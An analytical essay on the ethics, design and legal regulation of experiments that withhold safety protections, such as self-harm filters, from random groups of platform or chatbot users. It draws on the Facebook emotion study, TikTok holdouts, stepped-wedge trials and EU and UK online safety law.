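Random assignment can seem like the fairest way to decide who goes without. If several people have equal claims to something and there isn't enough for all of them, a lottery gives each the same chance and prevents favoritism. For example, if a charity can afford to support only half of the poor households in a village, it has to leave some out, and drawing lots seems at least as fair as letting an official choose.

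People who are randomly assigned weaker protection may still resent it. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* sets out the objection that randomizing treats equal people unequally, and describes trials in Kenya and South Africa in which some people in the control groups thought the division was unfair.

The argument holds only when protection is scarce, though, and software usually isn't. Once TikTok could run its filter for 90 percent of American users, it could almost certainly have run it for the rest. When everybody could have a protection today, a lottery needlessly leaves some users without it.

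Some protections are scarce. A filter may pass urgent cases to human reviewers, who can handle only so many. The first version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers raised computing needs by almost a quarter, and a company short of chips might be unable to run something like that on all its traffic at once. But some people need a self-harm filter more than others, so a lottery is a poor first choice even when protection is scarce. The company should start with those at greatest risk and draw lots only among people whose risk it can't tell apart.

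A defender of testing can also argue that the lottery shares out a burden. Somebody has to be in the control group if anyone is to learn whether the protection works, just as somebody has to serve on a jury. This is better than the argument from scarcity, because software isn't scarce. But it holds only if the knowledge is worth having for the people who carry the burden, the company has no less burdensome way to get it, and no one carries more than necessary. Jurors are also told that they are serving, while users in a control group may not be.

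### Consent and the Facebook study

Most people in online experiments don't know they are in one. The argument from consent is that a company may expose someone to extra risk for other people's benefit only if that person agrees. On this view, accepting the terms of service doesn't count as agreeing, because the user doesn't know which test is running, what the risk is or how to refuse.

This became a public issue in 2014, when a study by Facebook and researchers at Cornell University caused an outcry. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had changed the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether emotions spread between people online. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, users were assigned to see slightly more positive language, slightly more negative language or no change. Users who saw more positive or more negative posts then wrote slightly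 more posts of the same kind.

Meyer and colleagues cite the reaction to Facebook's experiment as an example of the A/B illusion. Simonsohn explains it differently in Esade's interview *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* He said that Facebook's mistake was to put sad posts first in people's feeds, and that users would have objected even more if it had done this to everybody. His advice to companies that run tests on users is "Just don't harm them."

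Facebook's experiment had a stronger claim to equipoise than withholding a safety filter does, because it was unclear beforehand which feed was better for users. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) mentions earlier studies suggesting that friends' happy posts can make people envious and unhappy. Facebook's test also lasted only a week. Neither kind of company asked users for consent, but Facebook deliberately made some feeds gloomier, whereas a company that withholds a filter may leave the feed as it was.

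Meyer replies to the consent argument that nobody consents to universal changes either. Facebook often changes the News Feed without asking, and users who accept this can't consistently demand to be asked when it changes the feed for only half of them. That seems right when the two versions are equally good as far as anyone knows, because users then have little to agree to. The reply is much less convincing when the company thinks one version is worse for users. Giving someone a worse deal for the general good normally requires their agreement, and the worse the deal, the more it matters that they actually agreed.

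Accepting terms of service isn't adequate consent to an experiment. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on 1 percent of the users of a platform called TipTop, who had to accept assignment to tests when they created their accounts. The paper describes their lack of awareness that they were taking part as an advantage, since people who know they are in a study may behave differently. That is a sound scientific reason for secrecy, but an agreement is a weak form of consent if its value depends on people not noticing it. Straub and colleagues likewise criticize researchers for assuming that users who accepted a platform's terms have consented to a study.

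Companies could let users choose their own settings instead of assigning them at random, but comparing those who turn a feature on with those who turn it off can give misleading results. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) checked such comparisons against randomized tests for four Twitter features. All the estimates based on users' choices were poor, and for three of the features they pointed in the wrong direction. People who opt out of a feature differ from people who keep it in ways that the researchers couldn't correct for. This is an argument against replacing random assignment with free choice, not against asking people whether they are willing to be randomized. Volunteers may not be typical, but a comparison between two random groups of volunteers is still fair.

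Consent from the people in a test would also not cover everyone it affects. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted undisclosed AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. *Outer Limits* (2026) uses the case to show how experiments on a live platform can reach communities that never agreed to take part. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that the study had ethics approval, which evidently didn't substitute for asking the forum. Similarly, if a company doesn't filter the abuse that some users send, the people who receive it are part of the experiment whether or not they are in the sample.

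### Minors and people in crisis

Children can't give the kind of consent that would justify putting them at risk for other people's benefit, and someone in a suicidal crisis is in a poor position to weigh a research proposal. If testing a weaker protection requires consent that these people can't give, the company should leave them out of the control group.

The obvious objection to excluding at-risk users from a test is that the company would learn how a filter affects people who don't need it, but not whether it helps those who do. A self-harm filter does nothing for most users. OpenAI estimates that about 15 in every 10,000 weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and nearly all the information in a test of the filter comes from them.

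That reply shows that someone should study how protections work for vulnerable people, but not that the study should withhold protection from them. The fact behind the reply also makes withholding look worse. In a test of a self-harm filter with a control group of a million people, roughly 1,500 people carry almost all of the risk, and they are also the least able to notice that a protection is missing.

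Age is easier to act on than crisis, because a company often knows or can predict a user's age. A person may be fine when assigned to a group and desperate three weeks later. Straub and colleagues argue that researchers rely too much on fixed categories of vulnerable people and should ask which situations make someone vulnerable. They cite an analysis that found 68 such categories in 355 official documents on research ethics from 107 countries. In a long test, following their advice would mean repeatedly checking whether people in the control group are still at low risk. If a platform can detect a run of videos about suicide well enough to filter it, it can also detect when a user in the control group is getting one and move that user out.

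### A placebo for someone who asked for help

New York alleges that TikTok gave some users a refresh button that did nothing, which raises a separate moral problem. Unlike people in an ordinary control group, users who press a button to get away from certain videos have asked for help, and a company that fakes the result misleads them about their own safety.

Patients in an ordinary drug trial learn beforehand that they may get a placebo, and can decline. The usual defense of giving some users weaker protection is that doctors use placebos too, but the comparison fits only if users have the same notice and choice. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* raises the concern that placebo-controlled A/B tests may be unethical because they deny some people the treatment. If users don't know about the test, the company also misleads them.

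*Critical Condition* found that people tolerated experiments that involved deception, but this supports a company's experiment only if every option being tested is acceptable on its own. A company could not defend giving every user a safety button connected to nothing, so by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn's rule the placebo test is unacceptable too. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly argue that, with or without an experiment, it was objectionable for the dating site OkCupid to tell some users that they were better matched than they were, a practice that drew criticism.

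A placebo would be wrong even in equipoise. If nobody knew whether refreshing a feed helped, TikTok could reasonably have given only some users the refresh button. But it would still have had no reason to tell users that their feeds had changed when they hadn't.

### Random and systematic unevenness

Companies routinely give some users weaker protection without running any experiment. They release protections in certain countries first, build filters that work best in English, or offer paying customers more protection. These differences attract less suspicion than a random control group, though in some ways they are worse.

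Suppose a company releases ten protections and makes 10 percent of its users wait for each one. If it picks a new random group each time, the average user waits once, about a third of users never wait, and only 1.3 percent wait four times or more. If it always leaves the same countries until last, and 10 percent of its users live there, those users wait all ten times and everyone else never waits. The total amount of waiting is the same, but in the second case users wait because of where they live, and they may already have weaker regulators and fewer local services to turn to.

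Similarly, an AI company that gave its best self-harm filter only to subscribers would leave out people with little money and probably most teenagers.

There are good reasons for some systematic differences. A filter trained on English may not work in Amharic yet, and the law may require a different age check in the European Union. Being unable to provide a protection yet is better than being able to and choosing not to. But that excuse is weaker if the same languages come last every time, because the company also chooses how much to spend on each language. Differences between countries are at least easier to see. A journalist in an excluded country can find out that teenagers there lack a protection and complain about it, whereas someone in a random control group has no way of knowing that they lack it.

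Meyer's argument is strongest here. Meta made teenagers in most of the world wait more than five months longer than those in the US, UK, Canada and Australia for its protected accounts on Facebook and Messenger. That is nearly as long as the shorter of TikTok's tests, and Meta could learn very little from the delay about whether the accounts work. Anyone who condemns TikTok for leaving people unprotected should be troubled by Meta's delay too. But random assignment stops being fairer once a company keeps the same people in the control group for many tests, or for one very long one, because those people become a fixed class of less protected users.

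### Three cases

These arguments lead to different conclusions for different tests. The table applies them to the chatbot from the earlier examples, which misses 3,000 crisis conversations each week. If the new self-harm filter works, it will halve that number.

| | Canary for faulty code | Efficacy trial | Revenue holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users without the new filter | 99% for four hours | 50% for two weeks | 10% for a year |
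| What the company doesn't know | Whether the filter breaks | Whether it helps users more than it hurts them | How much usage and revenue it loses |
| Who benefits from the answer | The people waiting | All users, including the control group afterwards | Mainly the company |
| Does the company need them to stay unprotected? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extra missed conversations if the filter works | About 35 | 1,500 | 7,800 |

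The canary is easy to defend. It leaves the most people without the filter, but only briefly, and the delay protects those same people from a broken version. Asking for their consent would take longer than the canary itself. If a company lets a four-hour canary run for a week because nobody is watching, this defense doesn't cover the extra time.

The efficacy trial is the hard case. Equipoise would permit it only if informed people seriously disagreed about whether the filter helps users. Simply counting harms would permit it more often. Suppose the filter might backfire and cause 1,500 extra missed conversations a week instead of preventing them. If the company gave it to everyone and took a year to notice, there would be 78,000 extra missed conversations. A trial leads to about 1,500 whichever version is worse, because half of the users have that version for two weeks. The trial is therefore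 worthwhile if the chance of a backfire is above about 2 percent, which is far less doubt than equipoise requires. If ordinary monitoring would reveal the problem in four weeks, the chance has to be above 25 percent. The case for a trial is strongest when the filter could do harm that would otherwise go unnoticed.

When a trial lowers expected harm overall, it also lowers it for each user before groups are assigned, because everyone has the same chance of being placed in either group. Adults who understood this could reasonably accept the trial in advance, if the company gives everyone the better version as soon as it knows which one that is. But hypothetical acceptance is not actual consent, and it can't replace a parent's or a child's agreement. A company that wants to rely on this argument should at least tell its users that it runs such trials and keep minors on whichever version it believes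 is safer.

None of this justifies the revenue holdout. The company already believes that the filter protects people, yet it withholds it from some of them and gives them nothing in return. The best argument for the holdout is that a company will build more safety features if it learns that they cost it little revenue. Pixel Envy asked whether TikTok would have considered withdrawing the filter if it had reduced usage. If not, the company didn't need a year of measurements to decide whether to keep it. If so, the people in the control group were helping TikTok decide whether everyone else should lose the protection too, and it's hard to see why any of them would have agreed to that.

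## Which ways of testing leave fewer people exposed?

A company with a good reason to test a protection can still choose a test that leaves far more people without it than necessary. The best design depends on what the company is unsure about. For example, a test that counts a filter's mistakes may not show how people respond to those mistakes.

### Running a safeguard silently

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts shadow mode after tests on stored examples, stress tests in a simulator and replays of recorded events. A small canary release comes next, followed by a full release once engineers have tested the rollback and the monitoring.

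Someone has to check what the filter would have done. Moderation API, which sells moderation software, advises customers to list everything a new rule would have flagged and ask whether they would have acted on each item themselves. The company suggests enforcing the rule once the list "stops surprising you".

This finds false positives but not the harmful posts that the rule missed, because those never appear on the list. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers labeled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and judged 83.7 percent of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, compared with 2.7 percent of posts picked at random. A reviewer who saw only the moderated posts would conclude that the system was mostly right. The company therefore also needs to label a sample of what the filter let through.

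For the self-harm filter in the earlier examples, the most useful conversations to label are those where the old and new filters disagree. Suppose the new one flags everything the old one does, plus 1,500 more crisis conversations and 50,000 more harmless ones a week. If reviewers label a random 1,000 of these 51,500 extra conversations, they should find about 29 crises. That is 2.9 percent, give or take 1 point, which means the new filter flags roughly 1,000 to 2,000 more crisis conversations a week than the old one.

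Crises that both filters miss are much harder to count. If there were 1,500 of them among 10 million users, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 users' conversations to find 30. The company can instead sample suspicious conversations more heavily and give each of them less weight in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for online content in which machine learning helps choose the sample, a language model labels it in bulk and trained people check some of the labels. The labeling model is separate from the models that enforce the rules, which matters because a filter can't be relied on to detect the cases it missed.

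Even one day in shadow mode can be useful. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks the output of a system of AI agents for signs of fabrication. On the first live run, its rule against repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared for good reason, a mistake it would have repeated every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the program then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. That is a short enough run that the true share of days with a false alarm could still be as high as 11 percent. The run also gave no evidence that the program would catch a real fabrication, which had to be tested offline on a small set of cases.

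Because the new filter records flags without interrupting anyone, its records become misleading after the first flag in a conversation. Someone interrupted at the third message might never have written the later ones, so the company should count only the first flag in each conversation.

If the filter works, each week in shadow mode also means another 1,500 missed crisis conversations. Anthropic ran the weapons classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues developed in shadow mode for a month. That would be far too long here, because a few hours of traffic would supply the 1,000 conversations to label. A company that stores past conversations, and may lawfully use them this way, can avoid the delay by running the new filter on those.

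Reviewers of live conversations will also find people in danger whom the old filter missed. In the system for measuring harmful content, labels never trigger action against a post or user, which keeps measurement separate from enforcement. If a self-harm filter were tested under the same policy, reviewers would read that someone plans to die and do nothing. The company can instead record the label and then show that person the helpline banner, without changing the estimate.

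### Giving everyone the protection in random order

Medical researchers sometimes give a treatment to every clinic or district by a fixed date and randomize only the order. They call this a stepped-wedge trial because a chart of who has the treatment looks like a staircase. At each step, they compare the places that have the treatment with those still waiting.

*The Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study (GHIS)* (2014), a paper from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, IARC, describes how The Gambia introduced a hepatitis B vaccine in stages. Between July 1986 and February 1990, one immunization team after another began offering the vaccine. Of the 124,577 children in the study, 61,065 received it. Researchers knew that it protected against infection, but not for how long, or whether it would prevent liver cancer. Among participants tested at age 15, it was 96.6 percent effective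 against chronic infection. In 2014, IARC expected to be able to measure the effect on cancer by 2017.

Every team had the vaccine by 1990, but that did not help children born before their local team got it. Researchers were still surveying unvaccinated participants at age 20. Similarly, a filter that arrives in week ten of a rollout does not help a chatbot user who was in crisis in week one.

Researchers often choose this design because every group eventually gets the treatment. *THISTLE*, a Scottish trial of emergency training for maternity staff, used it because the hospitals already had reason to think the training worked, and its designers considered it unethical to leave some units untrained. Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, are not persuaded by this reasoning, because if it is wrong to deprive a control group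 of something effective, they see no argument that makes it acceptable to do so temporarily. They think the design still requires equipoise, or uncertainty about the treatment, though that uncertainty may be about the size of the benefit or how it compares with the harm.

The design can also leave more people waiting than an ordinary trial would. Suppose the chatbot company divides its users into ten random groups and gives the filter to one more group each week. In the first week 90 percent of users are waiting, in the second 80 percent, and so on, which is equivalent to leaving everyone without the filter for 4.5 weeks. That adds 6,750 missed conversations, while a two-week trial that splits users evenly and then gives everyone the filter adds 1,500.

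The company can reduce this by protecting more users at the start. If it protects 90 percent on the first day and adds the rest in five weekly steps, the total falls to 450, but the test loses some precision. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, 2019) gives the most precise schedule for measuring a treatment that researchers can't easily withdraw. If the treatment affects only one period, the treated share should rise steadily over time. People then go without the treatment for about half of the trial on average, so this schedule is a poor choice for a protection that probably works.

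Randomizing the order in which users get a protection makes the most sense when a company has to phase it in anyway. For example, a filter that refers urgent cases to human reviewers may have to be extended gradually as the company hires them. Choosing the order at random then gives much better evidence than comparing figures from before and after the rollout, without lengthening the average wait. Prost and colleagues consider this a powerful argument for the design, yet only one of the 31 recent trials they reviewed relied on that argument.

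Other changes during a long rollout can also affect its results. During a Zambian study of HIV treatment in pregnancy, the official threshold for starting treatment changed, and the researchers kept the old one for their evaluation. An AI company might update its model halfway through the release of a filter. In a stepped release, the update's effect is harder to separate from the filter's than in an ordinary trial, where both groups would get the update at the same time.

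### Small holdouts that end

Some questions can only be answered with a holdout, a group of users who don't get the feature being tested. On a page about "integrity holdouts", Meta describes testing product and safety features as standard practice. A company running a holdout should set its size and length beforehand.

The holdout should end automatically. If the software gives everyone the filter on the eighth day unless a named person approves an extension, the holdout can't continue just because nobody is watching. The company also needs a rule for stopping early, based on harm rather than usage. With a sequential test, it can check the results daily and release the filter to everyone once the benefit is clear.

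The obvious next precaution is to exclude minors and people who have shown signs of crisis, but this reduces the total number of people harmed only if the company keeps the limit on the test's size and length and accepts a less certain answer. Proving that a harm exists takes about the same number of extra harms whether the harm is common or rare. If the company excludes high-risk users and then enlarges the holdout until it has proof, about as many people will be harmed, spread across a larger group at lower risk.

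Some minors will be in the holdout anyway. If age prediction misses 100,000 of a chatbot's teenage users, as in the earlier example, a 1 percent holdout includes about 1,000 of them.

Excluding teenagers from the test also leaves the filter's effect on them unmeasured, and they may describe distress in different words from adults. If the company believes that two versions of the new filter are both better than the old one, it can still randomly assign each teenager to one of them. This would show which version works better for teenagers, but not how much better either is than the old filter.

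### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A platform that removes posts automatically already treats nearly identical posts differently. If it deletes every post that its classifier scores above 0.9, a post at 0.901 disappears and one at 0.899 stays. Comparing what happens after each is almost like running a randomized experiment, and the company doesn't have to withhold protection from anyone to do it.

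Horta Ribeiro, Cheng (who worked at Meta) and West applied this method to Facebook in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023). They point out that a randomized test of moderation would leave up content that may harm others, and that abusers could exploit the test. They studied 412 million public comments in English by adult US users between June and August 2022. Facebook used a classifier to score comments for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one.

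The score did not settle every case, because user reports could lead Facebook to remove a comment below the threshold, and other systems could spare one above it. The researchers allowed for this by dividing one jump at the threshold by another:

effect of deletion = jump in later violations / jump in the chance of deletion

For example, if the chance of deletion rises from 20 to 70 percent at the threshold and later violations fall by 0.1 per user, deleting a comment prevents 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, violations.

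In threads that had 20 or fewer comments beforehand, deletion led to about 0.95 fewer later comments that Facebook hid or deleted (margin of error 0.3 to 1.6), compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. Other people in the thread also broke the rules less. But the threads received about 13 fewer comments in total, compared with an average of 28 just below the threshold, so rule-breaking fell partly because people commented less. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads.

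First-time offenders, who also received a warning, had 0.12 fewer violations over the next week than users just below the threshold, a reduction of about half. They posted less at first. After four weeks, how much they posted was no longer clearly different, but they still had fewer violations. At the lower threshold, hiding comments had no clear effect on later behavior.

These results apply only to borderline comments. Deleting an explicit death threat might have a different effect. Facebook generally hid comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compared deletion with hiding, not with leaving a comment fully visible. The study also counted only the violations that Facebook acted on, so a user who learned to phrase threats more carefully would appear to have improved.

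The method needs a very large service, since only about 240,000 threads contained a comment close enough to the deletion threshold. It also works only after the safeguard is running, so it can't replace checks before release.

### Why observation is usually not enough

Facebook's threshold was informative because users did not choose which side of it they were on. When people choose whether to have a protection, comparing users with and without it is much less reliable, as Milli and colleagues found at Twitter. Their comparisons got even the direction of the effect right for only one feature, the quality filter, which hides notifications that look automated or duplicated.

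Even there, comparing people who kept the filter with people who turned it off made the reduction in blocking of strangers look 2.5 to 5 times as large as it was. If a company overestimated a self-harm filter's effect by the same factor and concluded that it caught 1,500 more crises a week, the true number would be between 300 and 600.

Each comparison involved millions of users, so the problem was not a lack of data. The researchers adjusted for up to twelve characteristics, such as account age and number of followers, after which the two groups were reasonably well matched on almost all of them by a standard check. The people who opted out, between 1 and 10 percent, must have differed in other ways. Perhaps they already received more unwanted notifications.

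Milli and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in comparing users who chose different settings. The comparison works only if researchers can model what each user wants, but platforms offer choices partly because nobody can fully model that. They exempt threshold designs from this criticism. A company that wants to avoid withholding a protection should therefore look for a rule that users don't control, rather than rely on users' choice of settings.

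### Randomizing by conversation

A company can also spread a test across conversations, so that nobody is always in the control group. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) tested ConvoWizard, a browser extension for the Reddit debating forum ChangeMyView. The extension warns users when a discussion is likely to turn hostile and shows whether their draft reply would make that more or less likely.

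Volunteers first used the full tool for 30 days. Then, for 60 days, the software decided at random, with equal chances, whether to show its warnings in the discussions under each post. The researchers didn't want a permanent control group because few people would keep an extension that did nothing. Each participant instead served as their own comparison, which gave 334 matched pairs of replies.

In risky discussions, participants spent 9 percent longer on their replies when they saw a warning, about 190 seconds instead of 174. Their drafts also tended to become slightly less risky as they wrote, while drafts without the warning became slightly riskier. These effects were modest, and only 14 people finished the second phase. The same algorithm produced the warnings and the risk scores, so participants may have learned to satisfy the algorithm without becoming more civil. In a survey after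 the first phase, 62 percent said that unnecessary warnings were a common problem.

This design spreads the burden across users without reducing it, because half of the conversations still go without the protection, as in an even split between users. Someone who learns from a warning on Monday may write more carefully on Tuesday without one, which makes the tool look less effective than it is. These drawbacks are acceptable for a mild prompt like ConvoWizard's, but the design would be a bad choice for a self-harm filter. A person may have only one crisis, and someone who has come to expect the helpline banner might find it missing.

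### Getting a community's agreement

Chang and colleagues asked ChangeMyView's moderators for permission before starting, because a faulty tool could affect people in the discussions who weren't in the study. The moderators agreed and helped write a public announcement, where members could ask questions or object. The University of Zurich researchers did not ask the moderators before running their study on the same forum.

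Wikipedia offers an example at a larger scale. Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*, tested a page that offers new editors simple tasks and access to a mentor. Each of the 27 language editions had to agree first, usually after a public proposal and discussion. The researchers avoided the largest communities, some of which, like the English Wikipedia, have grown resistant to live experiments.

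The test ran from February to May 2021 and included 244,060 new accounts. Because earlier experiments had suggested that the page helped, the researchers gave it to 80 percent of newcomers instead of half. This raises the variance of the result by about 56 percent by the usual formula, a reasonable trade-off for leaving out far fewer people. The researchers published their plans and checked early indicators during the first two weeks. The page had a small effect, raising the chance that a newcomer made a lasting edit on the first day by no more than about one percentage point.

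Active editors agreed to the experiment on behalf of newcomers who had not yet joined. The researchers did not tell the newcomers about it, and the work did not go through a formal ethics review. That matters little for a page of editing tips that people could turn on or off in their settings. To test a protection, a company would need to consult people who resemble those at risk. A chatbot has no community of editors to ask, but its maker could present the plan to a panel that includes parents and people who have been suicidal. It could also publish the test's size and end date without revealing who is in it, so that abusers couldn't look for unprotected users.

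### Choosing a design for a self-harm filter

Suppose the company has good evidence that its new self-harm filter catches more crises, but doesn't know how often it will interrupt harmless conversations or how people will respond. The table compares the test designs for a service with 10 million weekly users, assuming the filter catches 1,500 more crises a week.

| Design | Who lacks the new filter | Extra missed conversations | What the company learns about false positives |
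|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode for one day | Everyone | About 210 | How many there would be |
| Ten random groups, one more each week | 90% at first, nobody after nine weeks | 6,750 | How many there are and how people respond |
| 90% on the first day, the rest in five weekly steps | 10% at first, nobody after five weeks | 450 | The same, with less precision |
| Random choice for each conversation, for 60 days | Half of all conversations | About 6,400 | Mainly immediate responses |
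| Holdout for one week | 1% | 15 | Responses within a week |
| Threshold comparison after full release | Nobody | None | How people respond to borderline interruptions |

One day in shadow mode is enough to count the false positives. Before looking at any results, the company should decide how many it will accept, say 50 harmless interruptions for each additional crisis caught. The true figure in this example is 33. With 1,000 labels, the estimate could plausibly fall between 24 and 52, which is too wide a range to show whether the filter meets that limit. With 4,000 labels, the range narrows to between 28 and 41. The two filters disagree on about 7,400 conversations a day, so there are enough to label, and labeling 4,000 at two minutes each would take reviewers about 130 hours. Stored conversations would provide the same labels without the 210 missed crises.

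If the filter passes, the company can run a four-hour canary to check for faults and then release it to everyone, including all minors. It still has to find out how people respond to being interrupted by mistake. To get a useful comparison from a 1 percent holdout, the company would have to run the filter silently on that group and identify the people it would have interrupted. In a week it would identify about 515 people, 15 of them in crisis, and it would be choosing to leave those 15 without the additional help.

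The threshold comparison avoids this. The company can compare users who scored just above the filter's threshold with those just below it and see how many in each group stop using the chatbot or give up on the subject. The method covers only borderline cases, which is usually a weakness, but it matters less here because many mistaken interruptions are likely to be borderline. The company could also randomly assign users just above the threshold to either see a banner or have the conversation stopped, so that everyone the filter flags gets some form of help.

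If the labels instead show more than 50 harmless interruptions per crisis, the company can raise the threshold and recalculate from the same scores. The filter would then catch fewer crises, but if it still caught more than the old one, the company could release it at that threshold while engineers improved it.

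## What does the law require?

None of the main online safety laws in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically forbids a company from withholding a new protection from a random group of users. The laws limit such tests indirectly. Some make a protection compulsory, so a company can't withhold it from anyone. Others require companies to assess risks beforehand, or punish them for misleading people. The table gives short answers for a test like TikTok's 10 percent holdout, and includes two bills from the US Congress.

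| Law or bill | May a company withhold a protection at random? | Must it tell anyone? | Who can see the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule (US research ethics) | Yes, because the rule doesn't reach most company tests | No | Only the company |
| DETOUR Act (US bill, defunct) | Only with consent, if the test is designed to alter emotions | Participants, a review board and sometimes the public | The review board |
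| Digital Services Act (EU) | Unclear, but measures against serious risks must be effective | The European Commission, before a high-impact launch | Regulators and approved researchers |
| AI Act (EU) | Only with consent, in tests of high-risk systems before sale | Participants and a national authority | National authorities and the Commission |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Not if the company needs the protection to meet a duty | The regulator, on request | The regulator, and a coroner after a child's death |
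| Minnesota's disclosure law | Yes | The public, if the test has 1,000 or more users | Everyone, for some results |
| US state consumer protection laws | Yes, unless the practice is unfair | No, but it must not mislead people | The state's lawyers, and the public if a judge unseals them |
| Kids Online Safety Act (US bill) | Only if this is consistent with reasonable care for minors | The public, in general terms | Independent auditors |

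### Research ethics rules

American universities and hospitals must submit many experiments on people to an institutional review board, a committee that can demand changes or refuse approval. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, imposes this requirement. HHS, the US health department, wrote regulations to protect people in research it conducts or supports, and 14 other departments and agencies adopted the core of them in 1991.

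The rule in eCFR's *To what does this policy apply?* covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It does not cover a social platform that pays for its own A/B test and needs no federal approval for the product. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company can argue that its test was not research because it only wanted to know whether to release a feature.

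Working with a university doesn't necessarily change this. Cornell's review board decided that the 2012 Facebook study of emotions did not fall under its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The federal rule, published in the eCFR, leaves in place state laws that give participants more protection. Maryland, for example, extends the federal requirements to privately funded research.

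Even if the Common Rule applied, it might not stop a holdout. A board can waive consent for some research that poses minimal risk. According to Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site, minimal risk means no more risk than people generally encounter in daily life or routine examinations. A platform could argue, much as TikTok did in court, that the control group was shown only the feed it already saw every day. A board might reply that daily exposure to runs of videos about self-harm is the danger under study, so it can't be the baseline for minimal risk.

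Four U.S. senators proposed the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), or DETOUR Act, to bring company experiments under review. It would have required services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period to get each person's express consent before dividing users into groups for certain experiments. Accepting general terms of service would not have counted as consent. Users under 17 could not have consented at all, which seems to rule out testing on minors altogether.

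Under the bill, an independent review board registered with the Federal Trade Commission could have blocked an experiment. The company itself would have designated the board, subject to the commission's rules on independence. At least every 90 days, the company would have had to tell participants the general purpose of the research and tell the public about any experiments meant to promote engagement, but the bill did not require it to publish the results.

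The bill defined experiments narrowly, covering only interventions designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. Facebook's study fits that definition, but TikTok could have argued that its holdout did not, because the filter was designed to vary the videos people saw. A 2021 U.S. Senate draft was broader and would have required a board to review behavioral experiments "of any purpose". That wording would probably have covered the holdout, along with many harmless tests of buttons and page layouts. AGORA's *DETOUR Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the 2023 bill as defunct.

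### Assessing risk before a launch

The EU's Digital Services Act applies whether or not a company calls a change an experiment. It places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU). European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* explains two of these duties. Article 34 requires a company to assess the "systemic" risks of its service, such as harm to minors' mental health, and to do so before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

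The TikTok Lite case was the first in which the Commission enforced the duty to assess risk before a launch. TikTok introduced this version of its app in France and Spain in spring 2024. It included a program that let adult users earn points by watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and exchange those points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. On April 17, the Commission asked for TikTok's risk assessment and gave the company one day to reply.

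TikTok missed the deadline. On April 22, the European Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the program, according to the announcement reproduced in CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok* (2024). TikTok voluntarily suspended the program two days later.

In August, TikTok promised to withdraw the program from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) explains that those promises became legally binding, so breaking them would breach the act and could lead to fines. The case ended without a fine or a finding that TikTok had broken the law, according to Communications Daily's *EC Closes TikTok DSA Case After Platform Ends Lite Rewards Program* (2024).

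The Commission's position was that TikTok had to assess the risk before launching, even though it launched in only two of the EU's 27 countries. On that reading, a company can't replace the assessment with a small first stage. The case ended in a settlement, so no court has tested that reading.

The act is less clear about a company that gives only 90 percent of its users a new safety filter, which is meant to reduce a risk rather than add one as the rewards program did. The company could point out that Article 35 lists testing recommendation systems among the possible safety measures. The Commission could answer that a measure isn't effective for people who don't have it, and that learning how the filter affects daily use is a poor reason to leave them without it for a year.

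TikTok's holdout involved US users, so the EU's Digital Services Act would not have covered it. The act's duties for very large platforms would apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designated it as a very large platform or search engine.

The UK's Online Safety Act imposes a similar duty without the EU's size threshold. Before a service makes a significant change to its design or operation, it must assess how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risk to them. It must keep a written record, which the regulator, Ofcom, can demand to see. Like the EU's duty, this one applies to changes, so it fits loosening a filter better than delaying one.

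Another part of the UK act applies more directly to holdouts. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to run proportionate systems designed to prevent children from encountering content that promotes suicide or self-harm. A service that needs a filter to meet this duty could hardly justify withholding it from a random tenth of children. It has more freedom to withhold a filter that goes beyond the duty, such as one that spaces out sad videos that are individually harmless.

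Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content recommends that higher-risk services testing changes to their recommendation systems on users also measure whether the change would expose people to more illegal content. Companies may meet their duties in another way, but those that follow the recommendation will have a measure of harm alongside their usual engagement figures. If a child dies, a coroner can ask Ofcom to obtain information from a platform about what the child encountered and the part the platform's algorithms played.

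### What European regulators and researchers can see

Very large platforms must publish versions of their EU risk assessments, which would be an obvious place to report how well a protection worked or how many people went without it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don't* compares Meta's and TikTok's 2025 assessments with internal documents from US lawsuits. The assessments describe many protections for minors but provide very little information about how large the risks are or whether the protections reduce them. The companies measure both in detail but rarely include that evidence in the assessments.

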